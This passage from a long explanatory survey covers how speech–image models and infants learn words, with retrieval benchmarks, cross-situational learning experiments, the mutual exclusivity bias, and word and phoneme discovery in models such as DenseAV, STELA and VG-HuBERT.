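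Many earlier models used a margin loss, which penalises a mismatch only if its similarity comes within a fixed distance *m* of the match's:

max(0, *s*(mismatch) − *s*(match) + *m*)

With a margin of 0.2, both mismatches in the example are already far enough away, so the loss is zero. The contrastive loss would still push them slightly further away.

*Audio–Image Alignment as a Continued-Pretraining Stage in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested whether a speech encoder benefits from the pairing of audio with images. It reports that learning to match the two improved the encoder's later performance at transcription. The same amount of extra training without images did not help, and training on shuffled pairs left the encoder worse than no matching at all.

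### Where the spoken captions come from

Most of the training data began as collections of photographs that researchers had assembled for other purposes. The survey gives these figures for the main English datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Captions | Speakers | Hours | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k audio | 8,000 | 40,000 | 183 | 46 | Read aloud |
| Places audio | 400,000 | 400,000 | 2,683 | 936 | Spontaneous |
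| Synthetically Spoken COCO | 123,287 | 616,767 | 1 | 601 | Synthetic |
| Speech COCO | 123,287 | 616,767 | 8 | 601 | Synthetic |
| SpokenCOCO | 123,287 | 605,000 | 2,352 | 742 | Read aloud |

For Flickr8k audio, Harwath and James Glass paid people online to read out existing written captions without seeing the photographs. Grzegorz Chrupała and colleagues made Synthetically Spoken COCO by running the written captions of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, through Google's text-to-speech software. The resulting speech has one voice, no hesitations and no background noise, which makes learning easier. Speech COCO uses eight synthetic voices, varies the speed and adds an occasional "um".

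The Places captions are closer to ordinary speech because people described photographs in their own words. The captions average 19.3 words, so the full set contains nearly eight million words, compared with about 37,000 in the recordings for CELL. But the speakers were still describing a photograph on request. A child hears far more speech that has little to do with what is in view, so success with captions doesn't show that the same method would work on what a child sees and hears.

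### How retrieval has improved

Researchers usually test these models by retrieval. The model receives a spoken caption that was not in its training data and ranks a collection of images by how well they match it. Recall@1 is the percentage of captions for which the correct image ranks first, and recall@10 is the percentage for which it ranks in the top ten. With 1,000 images and one correct image per caption, random guessing would give a recall@1 of 0.1% and a recall@10 of 1%. Scores depend on the size of the collection and on how similar the images are, so they can be compared only when models take the same test. They can also understate how well a model matches images to captions, because another image may fit a caption just as well as the one counted as correct.

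On the Places data, recall@10 in the search direction with the higher scores rose from 54.8% for the 2016 model by Harwath and colleagues to 60.4% for their 2018 model. Both models used an image encoder that had already learned to classify photographs. When Harwath's group trained the 2018 model's image encoder from scratch on the Places photographs, recall@10 fell to 31.4%. This was still far better than guessing, so the model had learned something from sound and images alone, but about half of its performance had depended on the image encoder's earlier training.

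On Flickr8k, the typical position of the correct image improved from 48th in 2017 to 18th with a 2021 model by Scholten and colleagues. Two later models in the table are MILAN, from a study of pretraining for spoken image search, and SpeechCLIP, which reuses the image encoder CLIP. *Listening for "You"* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares both with the model it introduces, which has the best recent results here.

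| Year | Model | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Harwath and Glass | not reported | 17.9% |
| 2017 | Chrupała and colleagues | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| 2021 | Scholten and colleagues | 10.7% | 40.2% |
| 2021 | MILAN | 33.2% | 73.9% |
| 2022 | SpeechCLIP | 39.1% | 83.0% |
| 2025 | Yang and colleagues | 52.1% | 90.1% |

Progress has been much slower on SpokenCOCO than on Flickr8k. Yang and colleagues reached a recall@1 of 38.0% on SpokenCOCO, only slightly above SpeechCLIP's 35.8%.

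A model can score highly without understanding the whole caption. If only one photograph in the collection shows a horse, recognising the word "horse" is enough to find it. The test by Ji and colleagues makes this harder because all the photographs show pedestrians and the descriptions differ in details such as clothing. Older speech–image models had a recall@1 of 12% to 34%, while the new model reached 63.4%. It also narrowly beat the best system that transcribed the speech and then searched with the text, which reached 61.6%. Matching speech directly to images can avoid transcription errors, such as a misheard colour, that a text search cannot correct.

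General-purpose models can still be poor at matching speech to images. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) tested a model that makes embeddings for text, images and sound, using Hindi descriptions and 3,701 images. The model's recall@1 was 7.25% from written Hindi but only 1.49% from speech, compared with 0.03% for guessing. Clean synthetic speech hardly helped, giving 1.70% in Hindi and 1.64% in English. This suggests that the model's speech embeddings carry much less of the meaning than its text embeddings do, since noisy recordings and the use of Hindi can't fully explain the poor result.

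### What the encoders already know

Most current models start from pretrained encoders, some of which learned from text. The first modern models took their image encoders from networks trained to classify photographs using human labels, so these encoders could already distinguish many kinds of object before the models were trained on any speech.

CLIP adds even more language, because it was trained to match images with written captions. In the SpeechCLIP models and in Yang and colleagues' model, the speech encoder learns to match the embeddings of a fixed CLIP image encoder. Yang and colleagues also trained their speech embeddings to match text embeddings. Ji and colleagues built on a model that takes written instructions as well as images and speech. So the best retrieval scores don't show how much a machine can learn from images and sound alone.

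Other encoders learn without labels or transcripts. DINO learns to give different crops of the same photograph similar embeddings, and HuBERT learns to predict hidden stretches of recorded speech. Hamilton and colleagues combined the two in DenseAV, which did better at retrieval than ImageBind, even though ImageBind's training included text and DenseAV has fewer than half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *VeS* (2025) uses later versions of DINO and HuBERT. *Seeing Speech and Sound* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also starts from DINO and HuBERT, and reports retrieval at least as good as that of earlier models.

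DenseAV is therefore better evidence than the SpeechCLIP models that a machine can learn to connect speech with images without text. Even so, people's choices shaped its encoders' training data. DINO's photographs came from ImageNet, which researchers assembled by searching for named categories, and HuBERT's speech came from audiobooks, in which people read text aloud.

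## Working out which word names which thing

A model can match whole photographs with whole captions without linking each word to a part of the picture. The caption "A brown dog is asleep on the sofa" has eight words, and the photograph might show a dog, a sofa, a cushion and a wall, each with its own parts and colours. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the standard illustration of this problem, in which someone points at a scene with a rabbit in it and says "gavagai" in a language the listener doesn't know. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or the grass. Psychologists call this referential ambiguity, and infants face it with nearly every new word.

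### Counting across scenes

One way to deal with the ambiguity is to wait for more evidence, as in the cross-situational learning that CELL used to filter its candidate words. Suppose a learner sees three scenes and hears two words with each, in no particular order. The first scene has a ball and a dog, the second a ball and a cup, and the third a dog and a cup. In each case the learner hears the names of both things. No single scene shows which name is which, but the learner can count how often each word and each thing occur together:

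| Word | Ball | Dog | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "dog" | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "cup" | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The highest number in each row gives the right answer. Now suppose that the third scene has the ball and the dog again, with their names:

| Word | Ball | Dog | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ball" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "dog" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "cup" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

"Ball" is still easy to match, but "dog" has now occurred as often with the ball as with the dog, and "cup" is tied between the ball and the cup. One scene with the dog and no ball would break the tie for "dog", but a hundred more scenes with both would not.

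Infants can learn from this kind of evidence at about a year old. In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) showed 30 slides to 55 infants aged 12 or 14 months. Each slide had two shapes, and a recorded voice said two invented words, such as "bosa" and "manu", without indicating which was which. Each of the six words occurred ten times, always with its own shape. The training took less than four minutes. The researchers then played one word at a time with two shapes on the screen and filmed where the infants looked. Of the 55 infants, 46 looked longer on average at the right shape. In each age group, the preference was reliable for four of the six words. Smith and Yu note that the infants may only have associated each word more strongly with the right shape than with the wrong one, without knowing that the word refers to the shape.

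Adults can cope with more ambiguity. Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, gave students under six minutes to learn 18 invented words. The students learned more than 16 on average when two words and two pictures were presented at a time, and almost ten with four of each. In a second experiment, also with four at a time, students learned about five words from a set of nine but more than nine from a set of 18, although they heard each word in the larger set fewer times. A larger set has an advantage because any two things appear together less often, so misleading coincidences are rarer.

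It isn't settled whether people keep a running count. In a rival account, "propose but verify", the learner makes one guess about a word and drops it if a later scene contradicts it. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), in *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, favour a mixture of the two, partly because people retain some knowledge of pairings they have not yet learned properly. They also warn that most experiments use few words and test people immediately, and that other researchers doubt how robust or lasting this learning is in young children. Learning from real scenes is harder still. According to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, infants tend to look at the most salient object in view. If the speaker meant something else, they may form a wrong link that they can correct only on later occasions.

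### A grid of image regions and moments of speech

A neural network can pick up the same regularities without a list of words or objects to count. In 2018 Harwath, Recasens and colleagues, in *Jointly Discovering Visual Objects and Spoken Words from Raw Sensory Input*, changed the two-encoder design so that neither encoder reduces its input to a single embedding. The image encoder produces an embedding for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid over the photograph, and the speech encoder produces one for each short stretch of the caption. The model then computes the similarity between every image cell and every moment of speech:

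*M*(*r*, *c*, *t*) = *I*(*r*, *c*) · *A*(*t*)

Here *I*(*r*, *c*) is the embedding of the cell in row *r* and column *c*, and *A*(*t*) is the embedding of the speech at moment *t*. Harwath and colleagues call the resulting grid of similarities a matchmap.

Training needs a single score for each photograph and caption, so the model has to pool the grid into one number. Suppose a photograph has only three regions and its caption has only three moments, with these similarities:

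| Region | "dog" | "on" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sky | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average of all nine numbers is only 0.28, although the caption fits the photograph well, because most words have nothing to do with most regions. The alternative is to take the best region for each moment and then average over the *T* moments:

*S* = (1/*T*) Σₜ max *M*(*r*, *c*, *t*)

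This gives (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3, or 0.63. A small object can now contribute as much as a large one. Harwath and colleagues also tried taking the best moment for each region, but taking the best region for each moment worked best overall.

Training raises this score for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. If many captions contain "dog" and their photographs have little in common except a dog, training raises their scores most reliably by making the network's representation of the spoken word "dog" similar to its representations of the image regions that show dogs. The same co-occurrences thus shape the network's connection strengths, though it never stores a table of counts.

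To test how well the network locates objects, the researchers used photographs in which people had outlined the objects by hand. They chose 100 pairs of words and objects, found each word in the spoken captions, marked the regions of the photograph most similar to it and compared these with the outline. The score is the area that the marked regions and the outline share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Marking the whole photograph would score 0.16. A network that learned only from photographs and spoken captions scored 0.18 on average, so some localisation emerged without labels, but it was barely better than marking everything. A network whose image encoder had first learned from labelled photographs scored 0.23.

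The two encoders also learned to represent particular concepts in the same dimensions of their shared space. In one dimension, the speech encoder responded most to the word "building" and the image encoder to pictures of buildings. Another dimension paired the word "rock" with pictures of mountains in general, a reasonable association but not quite what the word means.

### Separating the word "dog" from a bark

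Barking, like the word "dog", tends to accompany pictures of dogs, so a system that only tracks which sounds and images occur together might treat a bark as another name for a dog. DenseAV, by Hamilton and colleagues, uses two similarity grids, called heads. For each moment of sound, the model takes the highest similarity across both heads and all image regions, and it averages these values over time. Because a match in either head is enough, each head can specialise. A small penalty based on the product of the two heads' similarities for the same region and moment discourages both heads from responding at once.

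Half the training data were spoken captions of photographs, and the other half were video clips containing mostly natural sounds. One head learned to respond to spoken names and the other to the noises objects make, without any labels distinguishing speech from other sounds. The researchers measured how well each head's activity predicted which collection a clip came from. The score was 99.9%, where 50% would mean no separation. A second measure, of how inactive each head stays during the kind of clips the other responds to, gave 91.2%.

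Removing the penalty left the first figure at 99.9% and lowered the second to 86.5%. When the researchers also stopped taking the maximum over the heads, the figures fell to 64.1% and 70.3%, so most of the separation comes from letting either head supply the match. These scores come from two collections that differ in more than whether someone is speaking. Hamilton and colleagues show example clips where the heads separate a spoken name from a bark, but the scores don't measure how often the heads do this when both sounds occur together.

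DenseAV is also better than the 2018 model at locating what a speaker names. In the test, a synthetic voice spoke prompts such as "A picture of a dog". Performance was measured by average precision, which is high when the word is more similar to the object's pixels than to the rest of the picture. DenseAV scored 48.7%, and the 2018 model scored 32.2%. On a much smaller test with natural sounds, DenseAV scored 32.7%.

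The retrieval scores that researchers usually report can be high even when a model is poor at linking words to the things they name. When Hamilton and colleagues replaced DenseAV's pooling with a plain average, precision at locating named objects fell from 48.2% to 20.1%, but the model still ranked the right photograph in the top ten for 91.2% of captions, down from 93.8%.

### The bias towards one name per thing

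A learner who assumes that each thing has only one name can solve the second table of counts. The ball already has a name, so "dog" must go with the dog and "cup" with the cup. Children often behave as though they make this assumption. When they see a familiar object and an unfamiliar one and hear a new word, they tend to choose the unfamiliar object, as Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues explain in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*. Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel described this mutual exclusivity bias in 1988.

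Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, gave a speech–image model the same test. They trained it on single spoken words and photographs from 13 familiar classes, including elephants and clocks. They then played a word from one of 20 new classes, such as "guitar", and showed a picture of a guitar and one of a familiar object. The model chose the new object in 56% to 60% of trials, depending on which encoders they had pretrained, compared with 50% for guessing. With the kind of contrastive loss that many current models use, it chose the new object in 64% of trials.

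For a familiar word, the model chose the familiar object in 70% to 87% of trials, so it was not simply choosing whatever was unfamiliar. When both objects were new, it performed at about chance, so it had learned little about the new names from the backgrounds of training photographs. It chose the guitar almost as often when the new word was "ball" as when it was "guitar". The bias gives the model a useful first guess, but the model still has to learn the name.

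Nortje and colleagues traced the bias to how training arranges the embeddings. Training gathers each familiar class into a group and pushes the groups apart. New words and new pictures mostly end up between the groups, where they are closer to each other than to the familiar classes. The model does not infer that the elephant already has a name. Some new words end up in the wrong place, often because of how they sound. Given the word "bus", the model chose a picture of a boat over one of a bus in 91% of trials, and the two words begin with the same sound.

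Bilingual children are a harder test, because they learn two names for the same thing and often show a weaker bias. In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneață, Nortje and colleagues (2025) trained improved models on English, French and Dutch. Models trained on one language chose the new object in 66% to 68% of trials. Adding a second language lowered this figure by between half a percentage point and four points in five of the six comparisons. Adding Dutch to French instead raised it from 67.6% to 69.4%. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence at best that the models resemble bilingual children. Oneață and colleagues think bilingual training moves the models' representations of familiar images closer together, which makes new images easier to confuse with familiar ones.

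Large models that take both images and text show something similar. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave five of them a picture with an invented name, then asked them to name the same object, sometimes in an altered form. The models used the invented name least for familiar objects, such as a chair, and most for objects unlike anything in the real world. They also extended the invented names too far, accepting them for altered objects when people did not. Training on text alone does not seem to produce the bias, at least at small scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, found that text-only models trained on speech to children tended to repeat familiar nouns where mutual exclusivity would make them less likely.

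### Where the speaker is looking

Counting treats everything in view as an equally good candidate, but speakers usually give clues about which thing they mean. Yu, Ballard and Aslin (2005), in *The Role of Embodied Intention in Early Lexical Acquisition*, had 27 English speakers learn from a picture-book story in Mandarin. One group only heard the story, another also saw the book, and a third saw the book with a cursor marking where the storyteller was looking. After going through the story five times, participants had to distinguish Mandarin words from fragments and longer phrases. They were right 51.1% of the time with sound alone, which is about chance, 65.4% with the book and 80.6% with the book and gaze cursor. The gaze-cursor group was also much better at matching words to pictures than the group that saw the book without the cursor.

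Gaze helps because people tend to look at things just before naming them. Of the storyteller's 612 looks, 506 were at something he mentioned, and most looks at a named object began within the 900 milliseconds before he named it. But he said 9% of object names while looking elsewhere.

Yu and colleagues then built a model that used the speaker's gaze. Six people told the story in English while wearing a camera and an eye tracker. Only about 15% of their words named objects. The model grouped their utterances by what the speaker was looking at, searched each group for recurring stretches of sound, and estimated which sounds went with which objects. Of the words it correctly separated from the surrounding speech, it linked 88.2% to the right meaning. A version without gaze did significantly worse at both finding words and linking them to objects. Picture books suit this method unusually well,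 though, because the storyteller keeps describing what is on the page.

Children may use gaze for more than narrowing down which object a word names. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dare Baldwin's group in which infants learned a toy's name when the speaker was attending to the toy, but not reliably when she showed no sign of attending to it, even if she was touching it. A system that counted only which sights and sounds occurred together would have learned the name either way. Pointing is another clue to what a speaker means, and infants begin to understand what it implies at about 12 months.

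### Things that always appear together

Some mistakes come from words that don't name anything visible. Most of the errors Yu and colleagues found in their model's word meanings involved a few words, such as "happy" and "look", that often occurred with particular pictures. A stricter threshold or a more varied set of stories can remove some of these links.

A measure such as CELL's mutual information would also rule out a floor that appears in every scene. In the first table of counts, the floor would have accompanied each word as often as the right object did, but it would also have been there when the learner didn't hear the word.

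A wrong referent is harder to rule out if it appears whenever the right one does and never without it. If every dog in the data wore a lead and no lead appeared without a dog, "dog" would fit both equally well, however many scenes the learner saw. Contrastive training has the same limitation, because it can separate the word from the lead only if some mismatched photograph shows a lead without a dog. Assuming one name per thing doesn't help unless the learner already has a name for the lead.

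Gaze and pointing narrow the choice to a place, but they can't show whether "rabbit" means the animal or its ears, because both are in the same place. Quine's speaker was already pointing, and the meaning was still unclear. More photographs of whole rabbits would not settle it, but close-ups of the ears with captions that never mention a rabbit would help.

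## Finding words and speech sounds without text

In writing, every "horse" is the same string of letters, and spaces show where most words begin and end. A speech encoder has neither advantage. Speech runs on without gaps, and no two utterances of "horse" produce the same sound wave, because the speaker's voice, speed and mood and the background noise all affect it. Each speech sound also changes with the sounds around it. *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) describes a 1967 experiment on the *d* in "dee" and "doo". Listeners heard the same consonant in both syllables, but easily noticed a difference when they heard each *d* alone.

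Finding phonemes also seems to require knowing some words, since phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another, but words are themselves made of phonemes. CELL avoided this circularity by starting with a phoneme network trained on transcribed recordings. Räsänen argues that a learner may not need to find either phonemes or words first, because knowledge of both can emerge as a by-product of a more general task, such as predicting what comes next.

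### Learning by predicting sound

In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data themselves. One method for speech, contrastive predictive coding, uses an encoder that turns each slice of sound, about a hundredth of a second long, into an embedding. A second network summarises the embeddings so far and predicts the ones to come. Training is contrastive, as it is for captions and photographs. The prediction has to match the true continuation better than it matches speech from elsewhere. The predictions improve if the networks learn which sounds can follow one another, for example that a vowel always follows "str" in English. A passing noise doesn't help predict later sounds, so training does little to make the encoder represent it.

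Lavechin and colleagues (2025) used this method to build a model called STELA in *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories*. After the predictive training, STELA sorts the embeddings into clusters and replaces each embedding with the number of its cluster. Another network then learns to predict the next number, much as a text-only language model predicts the next token. STELA can therefore assign a probability to any stretch of speech. The researchers trained versions on 50 to 3,200 hours of English or French audiobooks, to cover the amount of speech a child might hear by the age of three.

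The ABX test measured whether STELA could tell phonemes apart. The model receives two recordings that differ in one phoneme, such as "bat" (A) and "bit" (B), and a second recording of "bat" (X). It passes if its representation of X is closer to A than to B, so guessing would score 50%. Räsänen reports that STELA scored 75% in its training language after 50 hours of speech and just over 81% after 3,200 hours, a gain of only about six percentage points from 64 times as much speech. Like infants, STELA did better in its training language than in the other language. But its score in the other language also kept rising with more training, while infants get worse at hearing some foreign contrasts.

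The second test, spot-the-word, checks whether the model can tell real words from invented ones. A synthetic voice says a real word and a similar non-word, such as "camp" and "pamp", and the model passes if it gives the real word the higher probability. After training on 3,200 hours of speech, STELA scored almost 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A learner that knew a quarter of the words and guessed the rest would do about as well. STELA scored higher on words that were common in its training data. Neither test requires knowing what words mean, which the model cannot learn from sound alone.

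### Phonemes, syllables and words in different layers

A visually grounded speech model has to find the features of the sound that help identify the photograph. To see what it learns in the process, researchers test the embeddings at each layer of its speech encoder. Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017) did this in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, using a network trained on photographs and synthetic spoken captions. According to Räsänen, information about words and meaning generally became easier to extract in deeper layers. The network also became better at telling apart words that sound the same but are spelled differently, which it could do only from context.

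Alishahi and colleagues looked for phonemes in the same network. They used a harder version of the ABX test, in which the matching phoneme appears in a different syllable. For example, "my" should be closer to "me" than to "be", because "my" and "me" share a consonant. The table follows the sound through the encoder:

| Stage | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sound features before the network | 72% |
| Convolutional layer | 73% |
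| Recurrent layer 1 | 83% |
| Recurrent layer 2 | 84% |
| Recurrent layer 3 | 80% |
| Recurrent layer 4 | 77% |
| Recurrent layer 5 | 75% |
| Final embedding | 67% |

Phonemes are clearest in the second recurrent layer. By the final embedding, the phoneme score is lower than for the unprocessed sound features. This makes sense because "sofa" and "couch" fit the same photographs, so training doesn't reward the network for keeping them apart in the final embedding. In another test, synonyms could be distinguished in the early and middle layers but not in the final ones.

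Words and speech sounds are easier to find in synthetic speech with a single voice. In *Can phones, syllables, and words emerge as side-products of cross-situational audiovisual learning?*, Khorrami and Räsänen (2021) therefore compared two kinds of network on both synthetic and real speech. In all cases, phonemes were clearest in the early layers, syllables in the middle layers and words in the deeper layers. The pattern also held for recordings of people talking to infants, which the networks had not heard in training.

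### What images add to a speech model

Since STELA learned something about phonemes and words without images, finding them in a visually grounded model doesn't show that the images helped. A better test compares the same speech encoder with and without visual training. Peng and Harwath (2022) made this comparison with HuBERT in *Word Discovery in Visually Grounded, Self-Supervised Speech Models*. To create VG-HuBERT, they paired HuBERT with a DINO image encoder, which also learns without text or labels, and trained both on SpokenCOCO to match photographs with spoken captions.

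VG-HuBERT builds its embedding of a caption using attention weights, which determine how much each moment of speech contributes. The researchers found that the large weights came in bursts, each of which tended to fall inside a single word. They then segmented the speech without using images, by discarding the small weights, treating each remaining burst as a word, and placing a boundary halfway between neighbouring bursts.

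In *Syllable Discovery and Cross-Lingual Generalization in a Visually Grounded, Self-Supervised Speech Model*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) found syllables by comparing the embedding of every moment in a caption with that of every other moment. In VG-HuBERT, neighbouring moments formed blocks of high similarity, each corresponding roughly to a syllable. An algorithm then cut the caption so that similarity was high within each piece and low between pieces.

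The usual score for boundaries is F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of predicted boundaries that are right, and recall *R*, the share of true boundaries that the model finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For words, VG-HuBERT had a precision of 35.9% and a recall of 27.0%, for an F1 of 30.8%. The table compares it with HuBERT before visual training and with HuBERT after further training on the audio of the same captions.

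| Measure | HuBERT | HuBERT, more sound | VG-HuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word boundaries, F1 | 16.4% | 16.3% | 30.8% |
| Word detectors | 404 | 500 | 1,167 |
| Syllable boundaries, F1 | 45.1% | 46.4% | 60.3% |

To count word detectors, Peng and Harwath sorted the stretches of speech under the bursts into 4,096 clusters. A cluster counted as a detector if it picked out a particular word with an F1 of at least 50%. The extra training on sound did little to improve the detection of word or syllable boundaries, so the improvement didn't come merely from training on more spoken captions. HuBERT lacks the component that produces VG-HuBERT's bursts, so the researchers had to calculate its attention differently, which weakens the comparison of word boundaries. VG-HuBERT also has a clear advantage in the syllable comparison, which doesn't depend on attention.

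The scores for words are still low, partly because a predicted boundary counted only if it fell within 20 milliseconds of the true one. On Buckeye, a collection of recorded conversations, VG-HuBERT reached an F1 of 34.1%, while the best sound-only method reached 36.4%, so images aren't necessary to score this well. But researchers designed the sound-only method to find words, whereas VG-HuBERT's only task in visual training was to match captions with photographs.

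Peng and colleagues found that VG-HuBERT's word segmentation peaked early in training and then declined slightly, even as the model kept getting better at finding photographs. In the examples they inspected, its attention skipped more words later in training, possibly because those words did little to identify the photograph. Räsänen describes a related study by William Havard and colleagues, in which an English model attended mainly to nouns and rarely to adjectives or words such as "the". A Japanese model also attended to *ga*, a particle that marks the subject of a sentence. Visual training can thus direct a model's attention to grammatical words, but only those that help identify the picture.

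Some of what VG-HuBERT learned from English carries over to other languages. Peng and colleagues measured an F1 of 79% for its syllable boundaries in Estonian conversations, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. This transfer is plausible because syllables are organised around loud, voiced sounds in any language. The model's ability to find words carried over less well. When the researchers required both ends of a word to be right, VG-HuBERT scored 26.6% in English, 15.5% in French and 7.1% in Wolof, where the best sound-only method scored 17.5%.

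### Turning continuous sound into discrete units

Each utterance of "kitchen" gives a slightly different embedding. A symbol in Harnad's narrow sense has to be a token that can occur again, so that a rule that applies to it once also applies the next time. Vector quantisation turns embeddings into repeatable tokens by rounding them off. The network keeps a codebook, which is a numbered list of embeddings, and replaces each incoming embedding *x* with the nearest entry:

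*k* = the value of *j* for which |*x* − *e*ⱼ| is smallest

Here *e*ⱼ is entry *j*, and *k* is the number of the chosen entry. Suppose a codebook has only two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two people say the same vowel, giving the embeddings (0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.1). The first is 0.36 from entry 1 and 1.06 from entry 2. The second is 0.14 from entry 1 and 1.42 from entry 2. Both become entry 1, so the difference between the speakers disappears.

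Rounding makes the layers below it hard to train. A small change in *x* usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the loss doesn't change and those layers get no signal about how to improve. The standard solution is to pass the gradient back as if there had been no rounding.

Harwath, Hsu and Glass (2019), in *Learning Hierarchical Discrete Linguistic Units from Visually-Grounded Speech*, put codebooks of 1,024 entries at two layers of a speech encoder and trained it on the Places photographs and captions. They hoped the lower codebook would learn phonemes and the upper one words. With a lower codebook alone, rounding raised the error rate on an ABX test only slightly, from 11.4% to 11.8%.

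They also compared their model with one that learned its codes by reconstructing the sound of the same captions, without photographs. That model had an error rate of 24.9%, compared with 14.5% for a codebook in the visually grounded model that carried about as much information per second. Reconstructing a recording requires information about the speaker's voice as well as the words, but choosing a photograph does not. But the two networks also differed in design, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

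In the upper codebook, 279 entries became word detectors. Entry 596, for example, detected "kitchen" with 92% precision and 89% recall. The researchers had trained the upper codebook before adding the lower one. When they reversed the order, the same network learned only a handful of word detectors, and its upper codebook represented phonemes instead. Whether a network learns word-like units from speech and images can therefore depend on the order in which its parts are trained.

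Entry 596 has some properties of a grounded symbol. Its number is as arbitrary as a written word, the entry recurs when different people say "kitchen", and training has connected it to photographs of kitchens. These properties make it similar to the names in Harnad's scheme before they combine into definitions. The experiment didn't test whether entries can combine by rule, as "horse" and "stripes" do in his definition of "zebra". The codebook also covers only a small part of the 40,000-word vocabulary in the captions.

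People do something like this rounding when they hear speech. Alishahi and colleagues describe experiments with artificial syllables that ranged gradually from "ba" to "pa" as the delay before the vocal cords vibrated grew longer. Listeners heard "ba" if the delay was under 25 milliseconds and "pa" if it was longer, and they didn't notice differences between syllables on the same side of that boundary. Infants aged one and four months also reacted only to changes that crossed the boundary.

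Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021), in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, argue that there is little direct evidence that infants have discrete phonemes. They propose that infants get better at hearing their own language by learning a perceptual space suited to speech, in which some differences between sounds become larger and others smaller. Lavechin and colleagues similarly suggest that phonetic categories may result from learning rather than be required for it. If so, a learner could recognise many words before having anything discrete enough to count as a symbol. To apply rules for combining words, however, the learner would still need to recognise the same word each time it occurs.

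### Recognising a word as it unfolds

People begin to recognise a word before it ends. After hearing "pla", they may consider both "plate" and "player", and the next sound helps them decide. Researchers use a gating task to test whether models work the same way. They play the model longer and longer pieces of a word and check what it has recognised after each one.

Räsänen describes two such studies. In the first, Havard and colleagues found that a visually grounded model relied much more on the beginning of a word than on the end, as people do. But people keep several candidate words active at once, while the model tended to favour one at a time and switch abruptly when later sounds contradicted it. Its output could therefore match a person's by the end of the word even though the process was different.

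In the second study, Danny Merkx and colleagues used real speech and found that a noun was harder for their model to recognise if many other words began the same way. Having many similar-sounding words helped the model recognise rare nouns, perhaps because training on one word carried over to similar ones. It was more of a hindrance for common nouns, which the model had already encountered often in training. Studies of people have found a similar pattern. The model also learned to distinguish singular from plural nouns, but it was poor at verbs, since a still photograph rarely makes an action clear.

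### Building a vocabulary through images

A model can detect a word without giving researchers an easy way to tell which word it is. Two recent papers use images to attach written words to stretches of speech, aiming to help document languages that have few transcripts or no writing system. The first, *Connecting Speech to Words through Images* (Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026), used three captioning systems to write English descriptions of 10,000 test photographs that also had spoken English captions. Its vocabulary was the 100 most frequent suitable words that all three systems agreed on.

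To find the spoken word "snow", the method collects the recordings for every photograph whose written descriptions mention snow. It then uses HuBERT embeddings to search for the stretch of sound that most of them share. Of the ten best candidates for each word, an average of 67.1% overlapped enough with the word in the recording to count as correct, compared with 44.4% for an earlier neural network. Using transcripts instead of images to choose the recordings raised the figure to 91.7%, so most of the errors came from photographs whose written and spoken descriptions mentioned different things.

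The follow-up, *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026), linked English words to spoken Hindi. Comparing only the recordings likely to contain a word gave 23.6% correct. Accuracy was low partly because common words such as *hain* ("are") also recur across those recordings. Subtracting points for sounds that matched recordings where the word was unlikely raised the figure to 49.9%. Cross-situational learning also uses this kind of evidence. Converting the HuBERT embeddings to discrete codes first was faster but gave only 34.2%, probably because rounding removed useful detail.

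Language itself seems to be a small part of the difficulty. When transcripts were used to select the recordings, the Hindi figure was 89.8%, close to the 94.3% for English. A larger problem is that people describe the same photograph differently. When English speakers used a word from the vocabulary, a translation appeared in the Hindi caption only 22% of the time. English speakers might say "baseball" or "golf" where Hindi speakers said *khel* ("game") or mentioned the field or the players.

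Both systems get their written words from captioning systems trained on images paired with English text, so neither learns its vocabulary from images and sound alone. The captions also provide the evidence about which recordings to compare. Their phrasing can cause mistakes. Captioning systems often describe a lake or river as a "body of water", which led Pirlogeanu and colleagues' system to match the English word "body" with the Hindi words for water and river.

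## Learning from what an infant sees and hears

Parents describe what is in view far less often than people who caption photographs do. Researchers can measure the difference by fitting infants with small head-mounted cameras, which record roughly what is in front of the child while people talk.

### How often people name what an infant can see

The psychologists Elizabeth Clerkin and Linda Smith recorded infants aged 7 to 11 months at mealtimes, which took up about 56 minutes a day. They counted how often adults named common objects, and found that the object was present for about half of the namings. *A model of early word acquisition based on realistic-scale audiovisual naming events* (Khorrami and Räsänen, 2024) bases a simulation on these counts. Its figures work out to about 24 namings a day with the object present, spread across 80 words. The most frequent word gets about three such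 namings every two days, and the rarest gets one a month. These figures leave out the names infants hear outside mealtimes.

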